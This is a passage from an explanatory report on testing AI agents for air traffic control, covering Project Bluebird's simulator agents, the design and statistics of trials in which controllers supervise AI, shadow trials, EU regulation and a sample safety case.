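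### Retesting and replication

Carvell and colleagues do not state whether Hawk faced the same exercises in August as in January, but their reference to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents" suggests that it did. If so, the developers had already read reports on Hawk's mistakes in those exercises, and some of the improvement might not carry over to other exercises.

There is some evidence against that reading. The changes to Hawk were general, such as finding conflicts earlier, and would probably help in other traffic too. The safety result is also less open to doubt than the three passes, because familiar exercises should have made the test easier. The project could settle the matter by running both versions of Hawk on unseen exercises and having instructors grade the results without knowing which version was in control.

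The project promised an open sector and exercises for outside researchers, who cannot use NATS's private ones. Pepper and colleagues planned to release a public version of the simulator in April 2026, and the code is now available as Project Bluebird's *bluebird_dt*. A companion package, *Bluebird Gymnasium*, provides training environments in five sectors (X, Y, I, Xplus and Springfield).

Other researchers can therefore build agents for the same simulator, but the descriptions of the two packages do not mention examination exercises or instructors' grades, so the release does not yet seem to include a public version of MBT. A full replication would also need qualified instructors, whom most research groups would struggle to find. The project could make replication easier by publishing recordings of Hawk and Falcon in the open sectors, with graded reports, so that instructors at other providers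 could grade the same runs.

### What controllers noticed

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to watch Hawk and Falcon and comment aloud. The display highlighted the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision, which helped controllers find faults in the agent's reasoning.

In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The other aircraft was only 12 knots faster, a difference one controller described as "basically nothing". At that rate, it would need 25 minutes to gain 5 miles, and both aircraft would probably have left the sector by then. In another case, controllers could not understand why Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when the aircraft could have resumed its own navigation.

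So Hawk can be too cautious with a harmless pair of aircraft and still fail to keep other aircraft separated. Widening its safety margins would make the excessive caution worse. Its developers need better rules for deciding which situations are dangerous.

Falcon's complete plans were useful, but controllers found them harder to interpret because they contained so much information. The controllers often judged both agents to fall short of good controlling. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or which version of Hawk they watched. The comments therefore do not contradict Hawk's pass in controlling, though they suggest that working controllers may expect more than the exam requires.

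### Agents that have not taken the full test

Assurance Platform states that a third agent, trained by reinforcement learning, "has completed" MBT, but this seems to be part of an illustrative case rather than a real result. The paper describes the case study as a "plausible near-future scenario" and later raises the question of whether the agent should take MBT at all. Pepper and colleagues list only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents in the two rounds held in 2025.

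The project has, however, done research on reinforcement learning. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make small changes of heading or level and penalised them for giving frequent instructions. The agents learned to issue the changes in short bursts, which separate software combined into normal clearances. For example, four turns of 5 degrees could become one turn of 20. Combining the changes makes the instructions more practical for pilots. In navigation experiments, an agent with five possible actions performed about as well as one trained with 37, but these results do not show whether the agent would keep aircraft separated.

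Mallard, the agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, addresses the safety problem more directly. It is designed to simulate the plan with different winds and slow pilot responses before giving a clearance. It also simulates 15 minutes in which aircraft receive no further instructions. Mallard should reject Agent B's climb to 30,000 feet, because the simulation would show the breach at 3:33.

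When a plan fails, Mallard tries standard solutions in a fixed order, starting with sideways separation for head-on traffic, then a descent, then a climb. After each change, it simulates the whole sector again to check for new conflicts. It tries up to three changes in sequence before going back to test alternatives. If none works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, which its developers count as a failure.

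So far, the developers have tested Mallard only on a small subset of MBT scenarios with isolated conflicts, and a full assessment is still to come. A pass would not be directly comparable with Hawk's result, because Mallard relies on predefined lanes 3.5 miles either side of each route's centre line. Aircraft in opposite side lanes are therefore already 7 miles apart, whereas Hawk has to create that space by choosing headings.

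### Language models as controllers

Researchers outside the project have tested language models on parts of the controller's job. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a light aircraft flying around San Francisco Bay. The pilot's lines came from a transcript of a real flight with 36 exchanges. The models reliably imitated the form of controllers' speech but were weaker on its content. One model replied "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and sent the pilot to another frequency. It answered correctly when the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, so its previous mistakes had contributed to the error.

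This experiment covers the radio work that MBT leaves out, but not separating traffic. The pilot's lines were fixed, so a bad instruction could not affect the aircraft's movement. The results also don't show the limit of what language models can do, because the researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.5, only as a judge.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) tested models on simulated small drones that did respond to them. The original model had a high rate of near mid-air collisions. Further training on examples labelled to reflect human judgement produced the safest and most reliable results overall. But the paper measured success by the share of drones that finished without a near mid-air collision, so a drone that avoided one only through a late correction would score the same as one that was never at risk.

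## Testing controllers and AI together

Carvell and colleagues tested agents that worked alone, so a pass in MBT would not show whether a controller could supervise the agent. Testing that requires a trial in which the controller and the agent work together.

Trials of controllers and AI together often measure whether controllers can handle more traffic with AI and whether they are comfortable using it. A provider needs to know both, but a trial can produce encouraging results on both without testing oversight.

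### Designing the trial

Most of a test's design depends on the research question. For the Medway agent that issues routine level changes, the question might be whether controllers correct at least 90% of its wrong clearances before aircraft lose separation, at the highest traffic level the agent may handle. The provider should set the 90% threshold and the traffic level in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to report whichever measure came out well.

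In autumn 2023, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested whether one controller with six support tools could do work that normally takes two. Some of the tools highlighted conflicts or proposed conflict-free routes. The seven participants were controllers from Germany and Austria with an average of nearly nine years' experience (*Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, 2025). They worked a sector over north-west Germany in DLR's simulator.

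The participants knew neither the sector nor the system, so DLR kept traffic to at most 80% of the sector's declared capacity (the most aircraft the provider allows into it in a given period), assuming this would feel like a full load to newcomers. This is reasonable for a proof of concept, but unfamiliarity would be a bigger problem in a trial of oversight, because controllers recognise an odd clearance partly by knowing what is normal in their sector. Participants should hold a licence for the sector or, if it is fictional, practise until they know it well. They also shouldn't all be volunteers keen on automation.

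DLR gave its controllers one day of theory and practice before two days of measured runs. With a fixed amount of training, some people will still be learning the interface when the measurements start. It would be better to train everyone to a standard, such as correctly predicting nine of the agent's next ten clearances and taking back all the traffic without help.

Tests should include both heavy and light traffic, because controllers may not have time to check the agent when traffic is heavy and may stop paying attention when it is light. DLR used traffic levels of 40% and 80% of declared capacity.

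The comparison without AI is harder to get right, because it should differ from the AI condition in only one way. DLR's two-person teams gave clearances by radio, while the single controllers could send common clearances to every aircraft by data link. At the higher traffic level, team controllers spent 22% of the run talking to pilots and single controllers spent 2%. Any benefit might therefore come from the data link, which the researchers consider the main reason for the lower workload they inferred. A third condition, in which two controllers had a data link but no new tools, would have been useful.

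To have a comparison for planted errors, researchers can also build the same conflict into the runs without AI. The agent causes the conflict in the AI runs by clearing BAW123 to AEU666's level, while in the other runs BAW123 is already climbing to that level when the controller takes over the sector. If controllers take a minute longer to notice the agent's conflict, supervising has probably made them slower.

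Controllers improve with practice and get tired, so the order of conditions should vary. With four conditions, A to D, researchers can use the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each condition then comes once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. DLR changed the order between pairs of controllers and reused traffic with new callsigns, which made it harder to recognise. But DLR ran each controller's single-controller scenarios one after another on the same day, so a good or bad day could still have affected the comparison.

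Finally, the tests need planned AI errors. DLR scripted several surprises, including wrong readbacks, a sick passenger, pilots who climbed at the wrong rate, and failed data-link messages that the display flagged. Its list does not include wrong advice from the support tools. For the Medway agent, the errors should include a clearance to an occupied level, a necessary clearance that the agent never issues, and wrong data that affects both the agent's decision and its explanation. Instructors should confirm beforehand that each one is an error and work out the last moment a correction would work. The tests should also pair each error with a similar situation in which the agent's clearance is right, or controllers may learn to reject every climb near crossing traffic.

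### What to measure

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness | What it tells a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation and efficiency | Logs record breaches, distance flown and missed exit levels | Breaches are rare, and the log doesn't show who prevented one | How well controller and AI perform together; indirect evidence of oversight |
| NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) | After a run, controllers rate mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration | One rating for a whole run hides short peaks | Acceptance, and roughly whether controllers have attention to spare |
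| ISA (Instantaneous Self-Assessment) | Every few minutes, controllers rate their workload from 1 to 5 | Busy controllers may not answer | Spare attention at that moment |
| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | Researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask about the traffic | It interrupts the work and relies on memory | Whether controllers know enough to oversee the agent |
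| SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method) | Researchers ask questions while the display stays on, and time the answers | A question can direct attention to a problem | The same, with less reliance on memory |
| Trust questionnaires | Controllers rate how reliable the AI seems and whether they would use it | High trust may be a mistake | Acceptance only, unless compared with the AI's real reliability |
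| Detection of AI errors | Researchers count the planted errors that controllers correct in time | Planted errors may be too frequent or too obvious | Direct evidence of oversight |
| Time to take over | Researchers time the interval from a failure until the controller has the traffic safely in hand | An average leaves out anyone who never notices | Direct evidence of oversight |

Traffic can be handled well in a test because the AI agent is good, the controller is alert or the run is easy. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason that researchers cannot infer the quality of teamwork from task performance alone. They recommend also measuring the controller's state and how the controller and the AI interact, including how they divide roles and how trust changes.

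Measures of workload can also disagree. In *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, controllers working alone with the tools reported a higher workload than those in teams, but ISA ratings during the runs showed no significant difference. Those working alone also answered the ISA prompts faster, in 6.6 seconds on average compared with 8.3, which suggested a lower workload. The researchers suggest that people in teams may instead have answered more slowly because they were talking to their colleague when the prompt appeared. They also excluded unanswered prompts, some of which probably came at the busiest moments.

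Questions about situation awareness need to cover the agent as well as the aircraft. A controller who can say where BAW123 is may not know that the agent has just cleared it to climb, or what the agent will do next. With SAGAT, a researcher could ask which level the agent has assigned and which aircraft it plans to move. With SPAM, the controller could look up the answer, and a slow response would suggest that the information is hard to find or that the controller wasn't following the agent's plan.

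Detection has to include false rejections, because a controller who rejects every clearance catches every error. Suppose controller A rejects 90% of wrong clearances and 10% of right ones, while controller B rejects 95% and 40%. A standard measure of how well each tells right from wrong is:

d′ = z(share of wrong clearances rejected) − z(share of right clearances rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The result is 2.56 for A and 1.90 for B. B catches slightly more errors but is worse at telling them from good clearances. If the agent issues 60 clearances an hour, B rejects about 24 good ones each hour and has to replace them.

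Average takeover times can also mislead. Suppose four controllers take over 40, 55, 60 and 90 seconds after an agent fails, and a fifth never notices. The average is 61 seconds, but it leaves out the fifth controller, who matters most. Researchers should instead report the share of controllers who took over within the time available, which here might be four out of five. They should also test failures that trigger no alarm, because an alarm removes the hardest part of the task, which is noticing the failure.

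### DIRC and 25% more traffic

DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller) is DLR's attempt to build a digital colleague for the human controller. It does some tasks itself, and the two can redivide the work as traffic changes. DLR developed it between April 2022 and March 2026 in LOKI, a project on collaboration between people and AI in aviation. In *LOKI*, Bruder (2024) describes workshops in 2023 and 2024 to check the design against its requirements.

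The main published result is that human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic in simulations than the sector's current maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* gives the same limit as 125% of declared capacity and reports that European controllers handled it "safely and efficiently".

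Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs, the comparison condition or the definition of "safely". Neither reports what happened when DIRC made a mistake or stopped working. DLR does not seem to have published a paper on the trial, so the 25% is best treated as a promising claim about capacity. Even that claim needs a comparison, because providers set declared capacity with some margin for bad weather and surprises, and two experienced controllers might also manage 125% of it for an hour in a simulator.

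DLR's plans for DIRC make the missing failure test more serious. Böhm, Meier and colleagues describe a single human controller working with a digital one in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, partly because controllers are scarce. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* cites an assumption that adding a second controller raises a sector's capacity by 60%, which would mean that one person can handle 62.5% of the team's traffic without extra tools. A single controller working with DIRC at 125% of the team's capacity would then have twice the traffic they could manage alone. If DIRC failed in a sector with a limit of 40 aircraft an hour, 50 would be arriving and the controller could handle 25.

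If that assumption is roughly right, even a fully alert controller could not take over at peak traffic. DLR could test this by switching DIRC off without warning at 125% and measuring how long the controller keeps aircraft separated, how quickly a second controller can help, and how soon the flow into the sector falls.

DLR's earlier trials provide more detail, though they tested support tools, not DIRC. In the 2023 trial, the two-person teams had seven losses of separation, six of them in heavier traffic, while single controllers had none in 14 runs. The researchers conclude that the single-controller system increased safety, but acknowledge that the difference was not statistically significant. Fourteen runs of 47 minutes come to 11 hours, so by the rule of three the true rate for single controllers could still be as high as about one loss of separation every four hours. The people playing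 pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected, which made errors more common than in real operations.

In light traffic in that trial, aircraft missed their agreed exit level 5.8 times per run with single controllers and 4.3 times with teams. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but the researchers suggest that the highlighting tool did not draw attention to exit levels and that a second controller might have caught the misses. Controllers who rely on a tool to show them where to look may overlook what it doesn't highlight. The Medway trial should therefore include errors that the agent's display does not reveal.

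*The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) reports a later trial with 12 controllers and two traffic levels, both above 80% of capacity. Workload ratings again did not differ significantly between single controllers and teams, but single controllers took significantly longer to answer ISA prompts, the reverse of the 2023 result. The two trials differed in other ways, but the higher traffic may have used up the attention that the tools had freed. That would weaken oversight, because a controller who is slow to answer a prompt may also be slow to notice a wrong clearance.

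Hunger and Materne also found that 10% more traffic raised workload ratings by 14% in teams and by 10% for single controllers, which they take as a sign that single controllers could handle further traffic growth. But these percentages depend on the starting rating. A rise from 40 to 45.6 points is 14%, and a rise from 50 to 55 is 10%, though the two increases are nearly the same size. The actual scores would show whether single controllers coped better with the extra traffic or started from a higher workload.

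### CODA and other SESAR trials

SESAR, the EU's research programme for air traffic management, has funded several trials of controllers working with AI. In one of them, CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), the proposed system would hand flights to an AI when it predicts that the controller will become overloaded. The system estimates the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance from brain activity and other signals, and combines these estimates with predictions of traffic and tasks.

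Veyrié and colleagues, who worked on CODA's design, describe three modes. In the manual mode, CODA only provides information. In the second, it recommends a change and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it starts the change and the controller can veto it. The design leaves separation and conflict resolution to the controller and limits CODA to less critical tasks.

Four controllers took part in the final validation in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that they used realistic workstations, spoke by voice radio with people playing pilots, and handled three traffic patterns (a steady increase, a gradual decrease, and two sudden peaks). A yellow circle marked each flight the AI was managing. At the lower level of autonomy, controllers approved each transfer of a flight to the AI. At the higher level, CODA transferred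 flights automatically, and controllers could take them back.

Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which he attributes partly to learning the system and partly to having to monitor the AI's flights. The second reason suggests that delegating a flight does not remove it from the controller's workload. If controllers had stopped monitoring those flights, they might have reported a lower workload, which would have looked like an improvement.

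In the trial, CODA also predicted the controller's workload and fatigue reasonably well, but its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. Of these states, vigilance probably matters most for oversight. If CODA fails to detect that a controller's attention is fading, it may hand over more flights when the controller is least able to supervise them. Measuring the controller's current state from brain activity worked better than predicting it, so a cautious version of CODA could use only the measurements.

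The project judges teamwork with one index that combines the controller's mental state, questionnaires on matters such as trust and acceptance, and traffic results. Bonelli calls it a strong indicator of collaboration between controller and AI. But a relaxed controller who trusts the AI completely could score well while barely supervising it, if the AI makes no mistakes during the run. Bonelli does not report planted AI errors or takeover times, which would show whether a high score accompanies good oversight. Because the project is at an early stage of research and the results come from four controllers, they mainly support further trials.

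ASTRA, another SESAR project, works on a longer timescale. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (Zaidan, 2026) describes a system that predicts complicated traffic up to an hour ahead and suggests changes of level, speed or route. Flow managers, controllers and supervisors took part in its simulations. Including all three was a good choice, because a flow manager may accept a suggestion that looks sensible an hour ahead but leaves a controller with an awkward conflict later, and a trial with only one of these roles would miss that handover. An hour's notice also gives people far more time to check the AI than the Medway controller would have, so a good result for ASTRA would not apply to an agent that issues clearances.

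### Research in Singapore

*Flow-Centric Air Traffic Control* (Bin Jumad, Tominaga and colleagues, 2023) describes team simulations with six controllers from the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore over 11 days. Each controller handled a group of flights with similar paths instead of a block of airspace. The researchers collected the controllers' opinions and concluded, among other things, that they needed to understand the complexity of this work better. The experiment did not test an AI agent, but it is relevant to plans to give an agent some of the flights in a sector, as CODA does. Two controllers, or a controller and an agent, then share the same airspace and have to agree on who resolves a conflict between their aircraft.

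*Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, by Pham, Ali and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University, proposes a closer partnership in which the roles of controller and AI shift continuously but the controller keeps the final decision. It warns that over-reliant controllers may turn their attention elsewhere, and that anyone who takes back control must first rebuild their picture of the traffic. The paper describes a concept and does not report a trial. Shifting roles would be harder to test than a fixed division of work, because researchers would have to plant errors both before and just after a change of roles, when the controller and the AI may each treat an aircraft as the other's responsibility.

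### How many errors are enough?

Suppose five controllers each face four planted errors from the Medway agent and together catch 18 of the 20. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time:

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of catching exactly 18, 19 and 20 errors. The solution, about 68%, is the lower end of the range. Applying the same method to the chance of catching 18 or fewer gives an upper end of about 99%. So the trial is consistent with controllers missing anywhere from about one error in 100 to almost one in three.

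That calculation treats the 20 errors as independent, but four of them came from each person. An attentive controller may catch all four and a tired one may miss several. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of errors by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors per controller, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same controller. If we assume ρ is one third, the divisor is 2, so the 20 errors provide as much information as 10 independent ones. Catching 9 out of 10 gives an interval for the catch rate from 55% to nearly 100%.

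Planting more errors for each controller adds little information. With ρ at one third, even 100 errors for one controller provide less information than three independent ones, so five controllers can never provide the equivalent of more than 15. To exceed that limit, the provider has to recruit more controllers.

The variety of errors also matters. If all five controllers face the same four errors, the trial tests only those four, and any group would look good if those errors were easy. Researchers can reduce this risk by preparing a larger set of errors and giving each controller a different selection.

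The simplest way to avoid repeated trials is to test each controller on one error. The table shows what a provider could conclude if every controller caught the error.

| Controllers, each catching their one error | Lowest true rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4, as in CODA's validation | 47% |
| 7, as in DLR's 2023 trial | 65% |
| 12, as in DLR's later trial | 78% |
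| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Groups of 4 to 12 controllers are too small to show a detection rate of 90%, even with perfect results, but they can still reveal problems. If three out of four controllers miss the same error, the provider has good reason to change the display or the agent before paying for a larger trial.

Repeated measurements from the same people can also make workload results seem more certain than they are. DLR's 2023 analysis used 308 ISA responses from seven controllers and treated the responses as independent when it tested response times. The difference in response times, which was less than two seconds, may be real, but a comparison within each controller would be better evidence.

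### Would controllers catch as many errors at work?

Participants in a trial probably check a new system unusually carefully, as the users of the HAIKU prototypes may have done. Researchers can't hide that a simulation is an experiment, but they don't have to say that it is about AI errors. They can tell participants that unusual events may happen, get their consent to not being told which ones, and mix the agent's errors with pilots' mistakes and equipment faults. After the trial, they should explain what they concealed.

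The agent's first error is especially informative because the controller has not yet seen the agent fail. Researchers should report how often controllers catch first errors separately from how often they catch later ones. If controllers catch 60% of first errors and 95% of later ones, the 60% is a better guide to how often they would catch an error at work after months without one, and a combined rate would hide it.

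Short tests are a harder problem because complacency may take months to develop. DLR's controllers worked one-hour runs over two days, and CODA's validation lasted a week. Longer campaigns, such as the months-long simulations Kirwan suggests, would be the best remedy, but few providers can spare the controllers. A more practical option is to have the same controllers work with the agent during their regular simulator training over a year, with no planted errors in most sessions. Within a single session, researchers can wait until late in a long, quiet run to plant the first error.

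Errors are also far more common in trials than in realistic use. If an agent issues 60 clearances an hour and four are wrong, its error rate is one in 15, whereas the agent considered earlier got one in 10,000 wrong. At that realistic rate, researchers would need nearly 5,000 hours of simulation to see 29 errors. They therefore have to plant errors more often, even though people tend to find a higher share of targets when targets are common.

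Researchers can measure this effect by giving different groups different error rates, such as one in 10, one in 50 and one in 250. If detection falls from 95% to 85% and then to 70% as errors become rarer, the provider can expect it to be lower still in service, though nobody can be sure that the trend continues in the same way down to one in 10,000. The group with the lowest rate would need about 120 hours to encounter 29 errors, which is expensive but possible.

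Airport security regularly tests screeners at work by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and managers can see how many each screener finds. Inserting wrong clearances into live traffic would be unsafe, but providers could insert them in regular simulator training and keep the records for years.

Even with these remedies, a team trial is more likely to overestimate the detection rate than to underestimate it. A poor result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. If rested controllers who expect surprises and see an error every 15 minutes still miss one in ten, the provider should assume that they will miss a larger share during an ordinary night shift, and set the agent's limits accordingly.

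## From a passed test to live traffic

An agent could pass MBT and do well in a team trial after controlling only simulated aircraft, on clean data, for a few hours. Before giving it any part in controlling airliners, a provider would still have to show that it can work in real sectors and cope with live data, and that its performance does not decline.

No regulator seems to have set out a route from a passed test to live traffic. In its hypothetical case study, Assurance Platform notes that the UK has no established regulatory pathway for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, even one that only advises. The steps below are therefore a suggestion, ordered so that the agent gains influence over aircraft gradually.

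| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides to go on | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training stages and real sectors, in simulation | Performance close to that of experienced controllers in every sector where the agent will work, including in storms and radio failures | The provider, advised by assessors who did not help develop the agent | Repeated failures to ensure separation |
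| Shadow trial | Months of decisions on live data, with controllers' reviews of them | The provider, with the regulator observing | Late decisions, or old data that the agent treats as current |
| Advice to a controller | A safety case, and a team trial with planted errors | The provider, and the regulator if it reviews the change | Controllers accept unsafe advice, or stop checking it |
| Limited authority | Records from the advice stage, and a new team trial in which the agent acts by itself | The same, because this is a new change | An unsafe clearance, or any clearance outside the agent's limits |
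| Monitoring in service | Continuous checks against limits that the provider set beforehand | A named manager who can withdraw the agent at once | Performance below those limits |

### Later training and real sectors

MBT covers only the Basic course. Carvell and colleagues plan to add functions that later training needs, such as airport departures and services outside controlled airspace, and expect to write new objectives for agents in each area. An agent that will only work above 20,000 feet can skip departures, but it should still cover radio failures, which can happen in any sector.

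In real sectors, Keane and colleagues would expect an agent to keep aircraft separated at all times and to match experienced controllers on other measures, as judged by statistical tests. Those tests can miss a real difference if they include too few aircraft. Suppose controllers send 2% of aircraft out at the wrong level and an agent sends 4%. With 100 aircraft each, that would be two against four, which could easily be chance, so the agent would appear to match the controllers. Researchers would need about 1,100 aircraft in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be better to decide beforehand how much worse the agent may be and require its developers to show that it stays within that limit.

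### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, an agent receives live traffic data but its decisions do not go to aircraft. Karp and Iannotta describe Project Bluebird's plan for such a trial. Data would leave the operations room at Swanwick, the London Area Control Centre, through a one-way link. The agent would give instructions to digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

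This comparison is difficult because the copies soon stop matching the real aircraft. The agent might turn AEU666 while the real controller stops BAW123's climb. Pepper and colleagues explain that an aircraft that has entered the agent's sector stays simulated until it leaves the airspace, while BluebirdDT replays the live positions of the others. If the agent's BAW123 reaches the next sector two minutes later than the real one, it will be 16 miles behind, among real aircraft whose controllers can't see it. A conflict there may be due more to the design of the trial than to the agent, so researchers should judge the agent mainly on what happens before the handover.

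They could instead reset the copies to the real positions every few minutes. The agent would then always face real traffic, but nobody would see how its plans turned out. A good trial would use both methods.

Live data can also reveal problems that don't appear in a simulator. Keane and colleagues want a warning whenever the data is too old, because after a 30-second delay, an aircraft flying at 480 knots is 4 miles from the position the agent is using. They would also compare the live data with historical data for the same period, and measure the effect of using weather forecasts instead of the more accurate records available afterwards.

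An agent must also make decisions quickly enough for live traffic. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could take the exam in real time. The agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning, and failed. Cannon blames processing power and considers the agent's design sound. But an agent that plans well only when given extra time isn't ready for live traffic, so testers should measure how long its slowest decisions take at the highest traffic level.

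A shadow trial still provides limited evidence about rare errors. A trial in one sector would have to run day and night for 125 days to collect the 3,000 hours needed to support a limit of one breach per 1,000 hours. The trial also can't show how controllers would respond to the agent, because they never see its decisions.

### Where Project Bluebird's trial stands

NATS originally described the project's aim as "the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials". The later plan for a shadow trial is more cautious. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that regulating an autonomous controller would take a very long time, so the project would then "step back" to more realistic uses, such as decision support. Marc Thomas of NATS hoped that the more ambitious research would still encourage regulators to consider higher levels of automation.

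The project planned the trial for 2026. In January, Keane and colleagues reported that they had recently gained access to live data but were still developing BluebirdDT's ability to use it. As of December 2026, the partners do not seem to have announced that the trial took place. The trial may be late, or they may not have published the results yet. IBTimes UK reported that a successful trial would probably lead to several years of operational trials with people before NATS considered introducing a computer-controlled system.

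Discussions with the regulator also seem to be at an early stage. Keane and colleagues planned a workshop for March 2026 to hear from regulators, government bodies and other experts about assuring digital twins. They do not describe an application to use an agent in live operations.

Neither Hawk nor Falcon has passed MBT, so a shadow trial with either would skip a step. The trial would be safe, because no instruction reaches an aircraft, and it could expose data problems early. But the provider shouldn't count the trial hours as evidence for a later version of the agent that behaves differently.

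### From advice to limited authority

When an agent starts giving advice, it can affect real aircraft for the first time. In Assurance Platform's scenario, the controller gives every clearance by voice and can accept, change or override each suggestion. The agent does not learn during the trial. A safety officer and observers from the Civil Aviation Authority monitor it, and an oversight board decides whether to continue. The case study does not specify what should make the board stop the trial, since there has been no such trial to learn from. The board should set these criteria before the first session. For example, it could decide to stop if a controller accepts even one suggestion that fails to ensure separation.

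A separate NATS trial offers a model for the first sessions, although it does not involve an AI agent. In Operation Blue Skies, controllers will move some flights over the Atlantic up or down by as much as 2,000 feet to avoid places where Google's AI predicts they would leave heat-trapping contrails. According to WTOP News' *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (2026), the trial will run on 20 to 40 days each winter, when there is less traffic, and 1% to 5% of about 10,000 flights will change level. International Airport Review reports that controllers will use existing procedures instead of new systems. An advisory agent could start under similar limits, but the provider would later have to test it in heavier traffic, where controllers have less time to check its advice.

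Giving an AI limited authority to issue clearances requires a new team trial, because a bad clearance is harder to notice than a bad suggestion. The first tasks should therefore be narrow, such as level changes well clear of other traffic.

Keane and colleagues suggest that an agent could give up control when live conditions go beyond those the simulator predicts reliably. An advisory agent can simply stop advising, but an agent with authority would be handing traffic back just as it became unusual, when the controller most needs time to understand it. So it should warn the controller several minutes ahead, and its existing clearances should keep aircraft apart in the meantime.

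### The safety assessment that the law requires

Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which the UK kept in law after leaving the EU, applies whenever an air traffic provider changes its "functional system", meaning the people, procedures and equipment that work together to provide the service. An AI agent changes all three. Even the data link for a shadow trial changes the equipment, so the provider has to show that the link cannot disturb live operations.

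The provider must notify its regulator of the change, which in the UK means notifying the Civil Aviation Authority. To decide whether to review the change, the regulator considers how complex or unfamiliar the safety argument is likely to be and how serious the consequences could be. It would almost certainly review an agent that advises on separation, and the provider could not then use the agent until the regulator had approved the argument. If the regulator does not review a change, the provider only has to complete its own assessment.

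In that assessment, the provider has to:

1. define the change, including how it interacts with the rest of the system, how it will enter service and how the system will work when parts of it fail
2. identify the hazards
3. set safety criteria, which normally require the service to be at least as safe as before
4. analyse the risks and reduce them until the change meets the criteria
5. check that the assessment covers the whole change and that the change meets the criteria
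6. specify the monitoring that will show whether it continues to meet them

None of these duties is specific to AI, but the last is particularly useful for an agent whose performance may change as traffic changes. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the regulation does not specify how often a controller must catch an agent's errors.

### A short safety case

A safety case is structured like the assurance case for BluebirdDT, with evidence supporting smaller claims, but its overall claim is about safety. It also describes the context, because the same evidence may not apply in another sector.

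This example is for an agent that suggests level changes in one real sector. The controller gives every clearance, and the provider keeps traffic low enough for the controller to handle unaided. The overall claim is that the sector is at least as safe with the agent as it was before, and the evidence for this claim is hypothetical.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent rarely suggests an unsafe level | It passed MBT, including safety | Its skill in Medway carries over to the real sector |
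| 2. Controllers reject unsafe suggestions (weakest link) | In a team trial, 59 controllers each caught one planted error | They check suggestions as carefully at work |
| 3. The provider will notice if either claim stops being true | Monitoring of suggestions, and regular simulator sessions with planted errors | The checks can find unsafe suggestions that controllers accepted |

Suppose the agent makes 60 suggestions an hour, one in 10,000 is unsafe, and controllers miss 5% of the unsafe ones. An unsafe clearance would then go out about once every 3,300 hours. The provider has to compare this with how often controllers give unsafe clearances without the agent, and include any mistakes the agent helps them avoid.

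Passing MBT is far too little evidence that an agent's error rate is as low as one in 10,000. At 60 suggestions an hour, the agent would make only 90 suggestions during the test, and even if all were safe, the true rate could be as high as one in 30. To show a rate of one in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 suggestions, all of them safe, which would take 500 hours. It could collect them through simulations of the real sector and a shadow trial.

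The second claim is the weakest because it is much harder to repair. The trial probably overestimates how many errors controllers catch, and the provider can't safely check this in live traffic. If controllers missed 30% of unsafe suggestions instead of 5%, an unsafe clearance would go out about every 560 hours, six times as often. The calculation also assumes that controllers are no more likely to miss the agent's errors than the planted ones. If a wrong altitude reading misleads both the agent and the controller, the controller may miss nearly every resulting error.

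The provider could rely less on the controller by adding separate software that allows only suggestions that would keep aircraft apart without further instructions. This would help most if the software and the AI used different data and different methods of predicting flight paths.

Monitoring should cover the agent's suggestions as well as accidents and breaches. At the rate above, a sector open all year would produce only two or three unsafe clearances, so a doubling could take years to notice. The agent would make about 53 unsafe suggestions in the same year, so a doubling of those would show within a few months. The share of all suggestions that controllers reject is harder to interpret. If it fell from 8% to 1%, the agent might have improved or the controllers might have stopped checking, and the simulator sessions would help the provider find out which.

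### What HUCAN found about certification

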